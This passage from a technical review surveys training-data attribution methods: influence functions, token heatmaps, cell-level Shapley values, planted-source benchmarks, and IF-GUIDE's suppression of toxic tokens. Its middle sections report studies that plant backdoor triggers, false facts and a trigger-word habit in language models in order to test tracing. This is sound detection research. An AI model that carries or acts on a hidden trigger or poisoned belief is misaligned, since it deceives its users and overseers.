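Bacha and George stop there, but their method for images uses a gradient rather than an exact split, and on this example the two disagree. Keep the label at 2, change the second feature to some other value $c$, and retrain. The prediction at the test point becomes $6c/(c^2+1)$:

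| Value of the training feature, $c$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after retraining | 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Deleting the feature by setting it to zero lowers the prediction by 2.4, which agrees with the exact split. However, the slope at $c = 2$ is $-0.72$, so reducing the feature slightly would raise the prediction. Koh and Liang's formula gives the same slope, $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times 1.2 = -0.72$. The slope is negative because the label stays fixed at 2. With a larger feature value, the model needs a smaller weight to reach that label, which lowers the prediction at the test point. The penalty reverses this effect only when the feature is small.

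Both numbers are correct, because the slope measures the effect of small edits and the fall of 2.4 measures the effect of deletion. A developer would be wrong to read the negative slope as "this feature pushed the prediction down".

The first feature of the same point has a value of zero and contributed nothing to the prediction, but its gradient is $-1.2$ times the model's first weight. If that weight is 0.9, the gradient is $-1.08$, and a gradient heatmap would colour this irrelevant feature more strongly than the one that matters. The gradient again correctly describes the effect of small edits, because if the point had contained a little of the first feature, training would have attributed part of the label to it.

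Other variants give other answers for the second feature:

| Method | Result for the second feature |
|---|---|
| Exact split of the prediction | 2.4 |
| Fall in the prediction after deleting the feature and retraining | 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients on the influence score, from a baseline of zero | 0.48 |
| Gradient of the influence score | −0.72 |
| Gradient of gradient cosine | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gets the sign right but the size wrong by a factor of five. The error comes from the influence score itself, which estimates that removing the whole point would lower the prediction by only 0.48. Influence functions hold the Hessian fixed when a point is removed, but removing this point would reduce the Hessian entry for the second weight from 5 to 1.

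Gradient cosine gives a blank map in this example because the test and training gradients point in exactly the same direction. Their cosine is at its maximum of 1, so small changes to the training point do not change it. Integrated Gradients was designed to solve the same problem for model outputs that are flat around the input. Real gradients are never perfectly aligned, so real maps are not blank, but the example suggests that a faint region may still be important.

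### Credit for single cells of a table

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a more principled way to divide credit. It credits each member of a team with the average of what that member adds when joining, taken over all the groups that could already be there. In data valuation, the members are usually training examples and what gets divided is the model's accuracy. *2D-Shapley* (Liu, Just and colleagues, 2023) extends this to single cells of a data table, where rows are examples and columns are features.

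The difficulty is that one cannot simply train on a table with a hole in it. Liu and colleagues therefore use only complete rectangles. Let $h(S,F)$ be the performance of a model trained on the rows in $S$ and the columns in $F$. Write $S^{+i}$ for $S$ with row $i$ added, and $F^{+j}$ for $F$ with column $j$ added. The contribution of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is what the row adds when the column is present, minus what it adds when the column is absent:

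$$M_{ij}(S,F) = \big[h(S^{+i},F^{+j}) - h(S,F^{+j})\big] - \big[h(S^{+i},F) - h(S,F)\big].$$

Suppose a model reaches 70% accuracy on some rows and columns, 72% with the extra row, 75% with the extra column and 80% with both. The row is worth 5 points when the column is present and 2 when it is not, so the cell gets the difference, 3 points. The cell's final value averages this quantity over every choice of other rows and columns. With $n$ rows and $m$ columns,

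$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{f=1}^{m}\;\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{s-1}\binom{m-1}{f-1}}\sum_{\substack{|S|=s-1\\ |F|=f-1}} M_{ij}(S,F),$$

where $S$ leaves out row $i$ and $F$ leaves out column $j$.

Liu and colleagues prove that this is the only formula with these four properties. The values of all cells add up to the performance of the model trained on the whole table. A cell that contributes the same amount in every combination gets that amount as its value, so a cell that never adds anything gets zero. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change any cell's value. The values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the values for each. The cell values in a row also add up to the ordinary Shapley value of that example, so they can be used to explain why the example scored well or badly.

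The method does well on the ridge example. If one divides up the test prediction instead of accuracy, the second feature of $(0, 2)$ contributes 2.4 in every combination and all other cells contribute nothing, so it gets the full 2.4. In general, though, the four properties guarantee a consistent division of credit but not a correct prediction of what happens when a cell is deleted. $M_{ij}$ measures how much a row and a column add to each other's value, and blanking one cell and retraining can give a different result.

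Computing the values exactly is impractical for all but tiny tables. A table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns has $2^{1020}$ combinations of rows and columns, a number with more than 300 digits, and each combination needs its own trained model. Liu and colleagues offer two shortcuts. One averages over a random sample of orderings but still requires many training runs. The other replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training, but the values then describe that classifier rather than the developer's own model.

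In *2D-OOB*, Sun, Shen and Kwon (2024) found that even the nearest-neighbour shortcut was slow. It took an average of 27 minutes on twelve datasets of 1,000 training rows each, while their own method took 7 seconds and was better at finding corrupted cells. Their method trains 1,000 decision trees, each on a random sample of rows and half of the columns. To score a cell, it takes the trees that used the cell's column but did not train on its row, and averages their accuracy on that row.

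Because of that last condition, the trees that determine a cell's score were not trained on that cell. The score therefore shows whether the cell fits the pattern in the rest of the data. This is useful for finding typing errors, but it doesn't estimate the cell's effect on the model.

Both methods also value each cell by its contribution to overall performance rather than to the result for one query. They need columns that mean the same thing in every row, such as "age", which rules out columns such as the seventh word of a document or the top-left pixel of a photograph.

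### Weaknesses from both sides

Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that training-feature attribution inherits the known problems of the methods it combines. The most practical problem with feature attribution is that a heatmap can look right even when it doesn't reflect what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, produced nearly the same map however much of the network they randomized. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores were soon unrelated to the originals, but the outline of a bird in the input image remained visible.

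The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, so the picture appears in the heatmap regardless of what the model has learned. A hybrid that applies Integrated Gradients to a training picture does the same multiplication, so if its heatmap traces a cow, that may be only because the picture contains one. Developers could check hybrids the same way, by scrambling the model and seeing whether the training heatmap changes. Bacha and George chose gradient cosine partly because it had passed such a test in earlier work, but that test covered rankings of whole examples, not heatmaps.

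Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on methods, such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change from a baseline and which treat non-interacting features separately. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, any such method gives identical scores to some pairs of models even though raising a feature would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Without further assumptions, someone who sees only the scores can do no better than guess which way the output would move.

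The ridge example shows the same gap, with a feature receiving a credit of 2.4 even though increasing it would lower the prediction. The theorem is about model outputs, but an influence score is built from the model's gradients, and there is little reason to expect feature attribution to be more reliable for it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and observing the output. For a hybrid, this means editing the training example and recomputing its influence or, better, retraining the model.

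Influence estimates can also be inaccurate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that they were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones. A hybrid method requires more from an estimator than ranking does, because it needs the score's slope with respect to every pixel or word. That slope can be wrong even if the estimated score is close to the correct value everywhere.

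Small changes to the query can also change influence scores. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) argues that, in a simple network, these scores become easier to disturb as the number of input values grows, so imperceptible changes to a test picture can alter which training pictures seem responsible. The argument depends on how strongly the parameter gradient reacts to the input pixels. Koh and Liang's derivative contains the same kind of term for the training picture, so the heatmap of that picture partly shows the same kind of sensitivity that makes influence scores unstable when the test picture changes.

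Finally, training is partly random, and the order of the training data can change the result. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give inconsistent scores when only this order changes. A single example can still have a real effect. In one experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small network retrained without one example differed from the original mostly by chance, and predictions of the difference had almost no correlation with the actual difference. Averaging over hundreds of runs raised the correlation to nearly 90%.

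Part of an example will usually have a smaller effect than the whole, so detecting that effect should take at least as many training runs. A heatmap from one trained model therefore describes only that model at best, and a heatmap from another training run on the same data could highlight a different region.

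## Experiments in which the true source is planted

A heatmap of ordinary training data is hard to check because nobody knows which parts of the data caused the model's behaviour. Some researchers therefore plant the source. They invent something that appears nowhere else, such as a function with a made-up name, and write documents that teach it. They then train a model on those documents and ask it about the invention. A correct answer can only have come from the planted documents, so a good attribution method should rank them above all other training data.

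Planting the true source takes far less computing than retraining without each example, but it tests scores for documents more directly than scores for tokens. Knowing which documents a model learned a fact from doesn't show which words in them it learned from. Most of these experiments therefore test token scores indirectly, by checking whether they help to rank the right documents.

An invented name is also easy to find by searching for it, so BM25, the keyword search, can do well without any information about the model. Newer benchmarks try to prevent this. *DataDignity* (2026) uses 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events, and adds altered versions, misleading documents on the same topics and reworded prompts. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to reduce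 the overlap in wording. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 then placed 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while gradient cosine placed 63%. Comparing the model's internal representations, which needs no gradients, did as well as gradient cosine. In earlier benchmarks with more overlap, keyword search had often done best.

### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property of the training data at a time, to find out why attribution fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

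In one task, the model learns invented functions that each return the same value whatever number they receive. The researchers added each function's name and value to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. For a function f2 with value v2, another language model wrote documents of roughly 110 to 170 words, in styles ranging from a cheat sheet to a mathematical treatment. The query is "The output of f2(67) is". No document about f2 contains the phrase "the output of" or uses an input from the range reserved for queries, so the model has to apply the fact rather than repeat a sentence.

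The other task teaches routing rules. For example, a depot sends each suitcase to the Cedar queue or the Birch queue depending on one of four properties, such as whether it has a red strap. A document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule. The query describes an item with a noun and a combination of properties that the training documents never use.

In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues teach a model 50 functions or 50 rules and vary the number of documents about each, $N$, up to 50. They measure Recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method places in its top $N$. If 50 documents are about f2 and 20 of them appear in the top 50, the recall is 0.4. A random ranking scores about 0.02 regardless of $N$.

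They also made a version of the function task with one distractor for each real document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(42) is v2", that copies the form of the query and ends in the right answer but concerns a different function.

As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Most of the other gradient methods did badly throughout. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every $N$. On routing rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32 when using its usual score.

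TRAK's recall collapses partly because the standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues used about 127,000, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51, although distractors still reduced it to almost zero. The researchers also kept training at about 1,000 steps as they added documents, so a model saw each document 200 times when there was one per function and only 4 times when there were 50. Recall may have fallen partly because each document had less effect on the model.

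BM25 scored 1.00 on both tasks and 0.96 with distractors, because the query contains the function's unique name or the properties that its rule uses. It took a few seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on an A100 AI processor. A developer who wanted only the documents about f2 would have no reason to use gradients. The benchmark is useful for comparing gradient methods with one another and finding out what goes wrong inside them.

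### How averaging hides a strong signal

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to dilution, the averaging effect that could hide the abusive sentence on the motorcycle page. Suppose a document about f2 has 240 tokens, close to the benchmark's average. Ten of them score 5 each and the rest score zero, so its average score is 50/240, or about 0.21. A distractor has 12 tokens, also typical, and each scores 0.5, so its average is 0.5 and it ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each text gives 5 for the real document and 0.5 for the distractor, so the real document ranks first.

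This remedy, top-k scoring, keeps the $k$ highest token scores and ignores the rest. It works only if the informative tokens are among those $k$, and under the usual training loss they often aren't.

### Why cross-entropy hides what the model has learned

The usual training loss, $-\log p$ for a correct token with probability $p$, is called cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which measures that probability against the probability of all other tokens together. By the chain rule, the two gradients are

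$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} - \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p} = -\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

For a single token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the log-odds gradient when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 1% as long when that probability is 0.99.

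Attribution normally uses the finished model, which has already learned the planted fact. It may predict v2 with probability 0.99 and an ordinary word in the same document with probability 0.2. Cross-entropy then multiplies the gradient for v2 by 0.01 and the gradient for the ordinary word by 0.8, so the word unrelated to f2 gets 80 times the weight. Log-odds removes this difference because its gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores always has a length between 1 and about 1.41, however confident the model is.

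TRAK already uses log-odds but then multiplies each document's score by roughly $1-p$, with $p$ averaged over the document, to return to cross-entropy. This worked very badly with distractors, because the factor was below 0.01 for documents the model had memorised and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, which the model predicted less well. The factor alone therefore raised every distractor's score about 20-fold relative to the memorised documents.

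If a model already predicts v2 with near certainty, cross-entropy correctly gives a small gradient, because one more copy of the document would teach the model very little. But a developer usually wants to know where the model learned the fact. Log-odds suits that question better, although it departs from the derivation of the influence function. Yu and colleagues change the gradients and, in EK-FAC, still compute the Hessian from cross-entropy, so the result no longer estimates the effect of giving a document more weight. Log-odds is justified by its better results in experiments.

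TracIn uses copies of the model saved earlier in training. With eight copies, it averaged a recall of only 0.21 on functions under cross-entropy, but reached 1.00 under log-odds. Copies saved before the model learned the fact might avoid the problem, but the training loss fell quickly, so perhaps most of the copies had already learned the answers.

### What the two changes achieved

The clearest demonstration uses Grad-Dot, the plain dot product of two gradients, on a model trained with 50 documents per function and as many distractors. Recall was 0.01 with cross-entropy and all tokens. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

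Results averaged over the different numbers of documents show how much each change contributes:

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
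| Routing rules, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, changing the loss was enough to find almost every document about a function. Choosing the top tokens was essential only with distractors, and much of its benefit there comes from the difference in document length, since averaging divides a real document's total score by about 240 and a distractor's by about 12. When Yu and colleagues added up the log-odds scores of all tokens instead of averaging them, Grad-Dot reached 0.85 and EK-FAC reached 0.99 with distractors present. Adding up would also have been enough in the small example above, where the totals are 50 and 6.

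Length can't explain everything, because documents about functions are all of similar length, yet keeping the top ten tokens raised EK-FAC from 0.59 to 0.89 under cross-entropy. Uninformative tokens therefore do obscure useful ones in some cases. The remedy failed for TrackStar, the gradient-based method of Chang and colleagues, which scored only 0.13 with distractors even after both changes. TrackStar divides each document's gradient by its length, and Yu and colleagues suspect that this again favours short texts, though they haven't tested that.

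### Do the high scores fall on the right tokens?

In one document about a routing rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the item names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words "Cedar" and "Birch", and the document rose to 12th. In the function documents, the value token appeared under log-odds among the top ten positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance, but under cross-entropy it appeared there at about the chance rate or less.

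These are plausible places for the fact to be. Because the researchers planted the fact, they know its two halves are the value v2 and the name f2, and the scores didn't single out f2. A fact document states its value several times, a distractor states it once, and documents about other functions don't contain it. Counting how often the answer occurs would therefore rank the documents perfectly, so high recall on functions doesn't prove that a method has detected the link between f2 and v2.

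Routing rules are harder to solve by counting. Every document contains both "Cedar" and "Birch", so a method must pick the relevant rule from 50 that use the same two answers. The best gradient method averaged 0.55 on these rules, well above the 0.02 of a random ranking. Even so, the result suggests that a good part of the success on functions came from matching the answer.

The right value of $k$ is also unknown outside the benchmark. Small values worked well for functions, while routing rules needed more tokens, presumably because a rule involves more words than a constant. Yu and colleagues could compare values of $k$ because they knew the true sources, but a developer tracing a real behaviour doesn't know them. A poor choice of $k$ could bring back the uninformative tokens or leave out part of the evidence.

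All the benchmark's answers are single tokens. A longer answer mixes gradients from words that state the fact with gradients from words that merely fit the grammar, so the query itself could be diluted. The fine-tuning was also aggressive enough to reduce the models' general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the original model answered 49.5% of questions correctly, and the three fine-tuned models that the researchers tested scored between 20% and 34%. A model that has memorised a few hundred short documents in this way may be easier to trace than one that learned a fact incidentally while training on billions of pages.

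### A test by removal and retraining

To see whether the changes help elsewhere, Yu and colleagues used an existing collection of 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from encyclopedia text. They trained mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model, and chose 50 facts that it had learned from this data. They then used each attribution method to pick the same number of examples to delete, up to 11,522 (less than 1% of the collection). They retrained the model without those examples, using eight random seeds, and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with the accuracy of models retrained on the full collection.

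The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, at the largest deletion:

| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

This is better evidence than recall because it measures what the model does without the examples. The choice of loss clearly mattered, but choosing the top tokens made little difference, changing the result by at most six points in either direction at any deletion size. The examples are short single sentences, so there may have been little dilution to avoid.

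The experiment also casts doubt on what counts as the true source. The collection comes with labels showing which examples state each fact. Deleting all 11,522 labelled examples for the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Deleting BM25's selection, which included 76% of the labelled examples, lowered it by 15 points, while deleting EK-FAC's best selection, which included 28%, lowered it by 46.

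Many of the other influential examples seem to have taught the model what kind of answer a question calls for. Deleting the examples that the log-odds scores ranked highest also reduced accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, but barely changed accuracy on unrelated facts. A page that says where one scientist was born may help a model answer where another was born, even though it doesn't mention the second scientist.

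The same may be true of the distractors. "The output of g2(42) is v2" contains nothing about f2, but it trains the model to produce v2 after the words that open the query. The benchmark counts a high rank for this line as a mistake, which is fair if the question is where the model learned about f2, but the line may still have affected the output. Models trained with distractors were somewhat less accurate overall, so the distractors didn't help in general, but Yu and colleagues didn't retrain without individual distractors.

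### Gradients that follow form

Experiments on question answering suggest why gradient methods might favour a text with the same format as the query. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, took questions from five test sets and rewrote the answers in seven formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They could then compare examples that shared only a subject to examples that shared only a format.

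The measure was the cosine between gradients, corrected for the noise in individual examples. Questions from different test sets scored about 0.4 when their answers had the same kind of format, and the same questions scored about zero when the kinds of format differed. The pattern held for models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining to the end of fine-tuning.

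Kim and colleagues also examined data selected by LESS, a popular gradient-based method for choosing fine-tuning examples. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS chose examples with single-letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these examples can improve test scores. A method that ranks examples by format may therefore correctly identify what changes the model's output, but a developer would be mistaken to read its ranking as evidence of shared subject matter.

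Their gradients cover only the answers in fine-tuning examples, whereas Yu and colleagues count the loss on every token of a document, so the result is only a possible explanation for the distractors' success. It still suggests that token scores could mislead. If a response begins with a stock phrase, that phrase may get a high score in every training example that begins the same way.

Jiao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they planted fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They scored each method by how consistently it ranked the unsafe examples first, where 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing internal representations scored 0.99 and LESS scored 0.63. They then added safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests, and the attribution methods often ranked the refusals as if they were unsafe. The methods' scores fell to 0.59 and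 0.37, while the score for Llama Guard, which classifies the text itself, fell only from 0.78 to 0.77.

### Planted harm and false facts

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents RepT, a method designed to trace harmful behaviour. It uses gradients of the loss with respect to the model's internal representations instead of its parameters. A chosen layer holds a vector at each position in a text, and the gradient for that vector describes how it would have to change for the model to predict the text better.

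To rank whole examples, RepT joins two vectors, the representation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response. It then compares the result for each training example with the result for the bad output. Its token score uses the gradients at every position of the response. Let $\hat g_t(z)$ be the gradient at position $t$ of text $z$, scaled to length 1. The score of token $t$ in a training example is

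$$s_t = \Big(\sum_i \hat g_i(z_{\text{test}})\Big)\cdot \hat g_t(z_{\text{train}}).$$

A high score means the representation at that training token needs to move in the same direction as the representations in the bad output. One backward pass per text computes all these gradients.

In the last layer, each position affects the prediction of only one token, so cross-entropy multiplies its gradient by exactly $1-p$. Scaling every gradient to length 1 also cancels that factor, so a confidently predicted token counts as much as any other. In earlier layers the cancellation is only partial, because one position can affect several predictions. However, RepT measures resemblance between texts, like the similarity scores that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used, and never estimates how training on an example changed the parameters.

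Li and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one task they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones. In another they altered 5% of 5,000 examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model respond abusively whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger. In two further tasks they mixed 100 false statements with 900 ordinary examples, replacing the chemical symbol for silver with sodium's in one and Canada with Korea in the other.

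The models learned the planted behaviour in every case. For harmful data and the backdoor, at least 98% of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest came from the planted set. For the false facts, the share was between 88% and 98%. LESS reached only 5% to 10% on the backdoor, little better than chance.

This is an impressive result for whole examples, but the tasks are fairly easy because any planted example counts as correct. A method has to separate the planted group from ordinary instructions, but it doesn't have to identify which members of the group caused a particular output. The harmful-data test also lacked the deliberately added look-alikes that made the methods perform worse in the experiments of Jiao and colleagues. RepT relies partly on comparing representations, which worked badly in those experiments, so its near-perfect precision might not hold if similar look-alikes were added.

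There is much less evidence for the token scores. Li and colleagues show only one heatmap, for a model that wrongly gives the symbol for sodium when asked about silver. The heatmap highlights the same wrong symbol in the two training responses shown, and the researchers call this word the direct cause of the error. But a search for the wrong symbol would have found the same word, and they did not check their claim by retraining the model with the word corrected. They also don't report, in the main text or the appendix, how often the token scores find the right word, although they could have counted this because they had replaced a known word in every false statement.

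### Tracing a behaviour through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training examples. It produces several responses to a prompt, each response gets a reward, and training makes the higher-reward responses more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test of whether attribution can identify the responses that taught a model a new behaviour.

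Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to use a particular made-up word in its response when a prompt contained a nonsense trigger. Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model briefly on 10 examples, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half the responses that used the word received a large bonus, and these responses were the planted source. Across three random seeds, the final models used the word in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

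Nautiyal had evidence that the bonus mattered. In earlier runs with a very similar set-up, removing the rewarded responses and retraining lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

Standard gradient methods, which ranked training steps by similarity to the behaviour, found the rewarded responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so a group whose members all receive the same reward contributes nothing. The bonus created such differences, and so also produced larger gradients. The standard methods had therefore found the steps in which the model learned something, whether or not it was the behaviour being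 traced.

Scoring individual responses removed that problem, but a simple measure of the probability the model assigned to each response predicted whether it contained the made-up word at least as well as any gradient method. By this stage of training, most responses to the trigger contained the word, and those without it were unusual for the model.

Nautiyal then corrected for this and measured how often the gradient's direction ranked a response with the word above one without it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The three runs gave 49%, 62% and 63%, and a fresh set of responses from the second model gave 53%. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the ranking was better than chance or that it was not.

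The gradient at the made-up word was more consistent. Nautiyal compared it with a target gradient built from places where the word occurred in the model's real responses. The cosines in the three runs were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, all clearly above zero. The full response contains many other words, whose gradients can easily hide this signal, as in a long document.

The target had to come from real responses. When Nautiyal instead inserted the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. A developer who makes up an example of a bad behaviour to use as the query could therefore get a useless or misleading result, even with a sound method.

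This result is promising for token scores but doesn't fully test them. Nautiyal knew which word to examine and doesn't report the same cosine for the other words in a response, so we can't tell whether the planted word would have stood out. The model also uses the same table of parameters to read and produce words. Two gradients that involve the same word share that word's row, which could explain some of the agreement. Kim and colleagues left such tables out of their comparison for this reason.

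The planted habit is also unusually easy to locate because it consists of one strange word. A habit such as flattery may be spread over a whole response, with no single token to examine. Nautiyal considers it an open question whether the signal would remain for habits of that kind.

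## What happens when the located tokens are suppressed in training

If the highlighted tokens really caused a behaviour, a model trained without them should show less of it. This is the most direct test of token scores, but each test needs a new training run. Researchers have suppressed tokens in four ways, which differ in what they can prove:

| Intervention | Does the model still read the token? | What training does at that position |
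|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Yes | Nothing |
| Hiding | No, it reads a placeholder | Nothing |
| Penalising | Yes | Makes the token less likely |
| Rewriting | No, it reads new text | Makes the new text more likely |

Ignoring or hiding the located tokens only removes something from training, so these methods come closest to showing what the original tokens did. Penalising or rewriting the tokens also teaches the model something new, which could change its behaviour even if the original tokens had little effect.

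### How IF-GUIDE chooses its tokens

Coalson and colleagues developed IF-GUIDE because deleting documents based on whole-document scores had worked badly. IF-GUIDE scores individual tokens, selects up to 2% of the tokens in the corpus, and trains a new model to avoid them.

The queries come from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and completions. Coalson and colleagues first tried completions from their own model, but too few were toxic and they were too alike. They used Detoxify, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1, to pick out about 20,000 toxic examples (above 0.75) and 64,000 safe ones (below 0.25) from the collection. They then averaged the gradient of the log-probability over each set and subtracted the safe average, $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$, from the toxic one, $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$. The subtraction is meant to remove the influence of ordinary language. For example,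 learning to predict "the" helps a model write any English sentence, so it should add about equally to both averages.

With the sign convention used so far, the score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = -\,(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_{ij},\theta),$$

where $L(x_{ij},\theta)$ is the loss on that one token. This is a target score. A high value means that learning to predict the token makes toxic text more likely relative to safe text.

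Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens worked badly in early trials, so the selection has several more steps:

1. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores. In a corpus of a billion tokens, ten million pass.
2. For each document, count the tokens above the threshold and add up their scores. Rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1, and rank the documents by the harmonic mean of the two.
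3. Go down the ranking and select every token above the threshold, plus one neighbour on each side.
4. Stop at 20 million tokens, which is 2% of the corpus.

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A document with a rescaled count of 0.01 and a rescaled sum of 0.5 gets about 0.02, while one with 0.2 for both gets 0.2. The ranking therefore puts documents with only a few extreme tokens near the bottom. This is intended, because earlier research had found that such documents are often irrelevant to the query. But the motorcycle page, with 20 abusive tokens, would rank below pages full of abuse, and the selection might reach its limit before including it. Training would then treat its abusive sentence like any other text.

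The neighbours mattered a great deal. With Pythia-410M, 43% of prompts led to at least one toxic completion when Coalson and colleagues selected no neighbours, 9% with one on each side and 45% with two. They suspect that the wider window takes in too much harmless text. The highlighted tokens alone were a poor guide to what to suppress, perhaps because abuse usually spans several words. The scores may also have been off by one place, as position scores are, although the published formula is for target scores.

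The last step changes the training loss. If $T_i$ is the set of selected positions in document $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_i) = -\sum_{j\notin T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j}).$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the other tokens. The second rises when the model assigns a selected token a higher probability, so training pushes that probability down. The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$.

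### What penalising the tokens achieved

Coalson and colleagues trained four models of up to about a billion parameters from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. They then sampled 25 short completions for each of up to 10,000 prompts and scored them with Detoxify. Their main measure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these over all prompts. For Pythia-1B, the results were:

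| Training data or method | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Word-prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.585 | 59% | 18.74 | 51% |
| Without documents containing banned words | 0.458 | 45% | 18.48 | 50% |
| Without documents that Detoxify flags | 0.375 | 36% | 18.58 | 49% |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 7% | 22.22 | 46% |

IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity about fivefold, far more than either filter, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 19%, and by 29% in a Llama model of similar size. It rose by less than 4% in the smallest model, and Coalson and colleagues think it rose more in the larger ones because they had too little training data. When the same loss was applied to models that had already been trained, toxicity fell by a factor of 3 to 5 and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

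The researchers used Detoxify both to choose the queries and to grade the results, so IF-GUIDE's improvement might have been specific to that classifier. They therefore graded the completions again with a classifier built to detect subtler insults and stereotypes. IF-GUIDE reduced Pythia-1B's toxicity on this measure from 0.548 to 0.245, while the Detoxify filter reduced it to 0.404. IF-GUIDE's reduction was smaller than under Detoxify grading but still substantial.

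### Ignoring the same tokens

The comparison with the Detoxify filter changes three things at once. IF-GUIDE uses influence to choose its targets, selects tokens instead of documents, and penalises what it selects instead of removing it. An experiment in the appendix isolates the last difference by setting $\lambda$ to zero, so that training ignores the selected tokens. For Pythia-410M:

| Training | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
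|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.57 | 20.80 |
| Without documents that Detoxify flags | 0.36 | 20.60 |
| IF-GUIDE, ignoring the tokens | 0.30 | 20.78 |
| IF-GUIDE, penalising the tokens | 0.14 | 21.88 |

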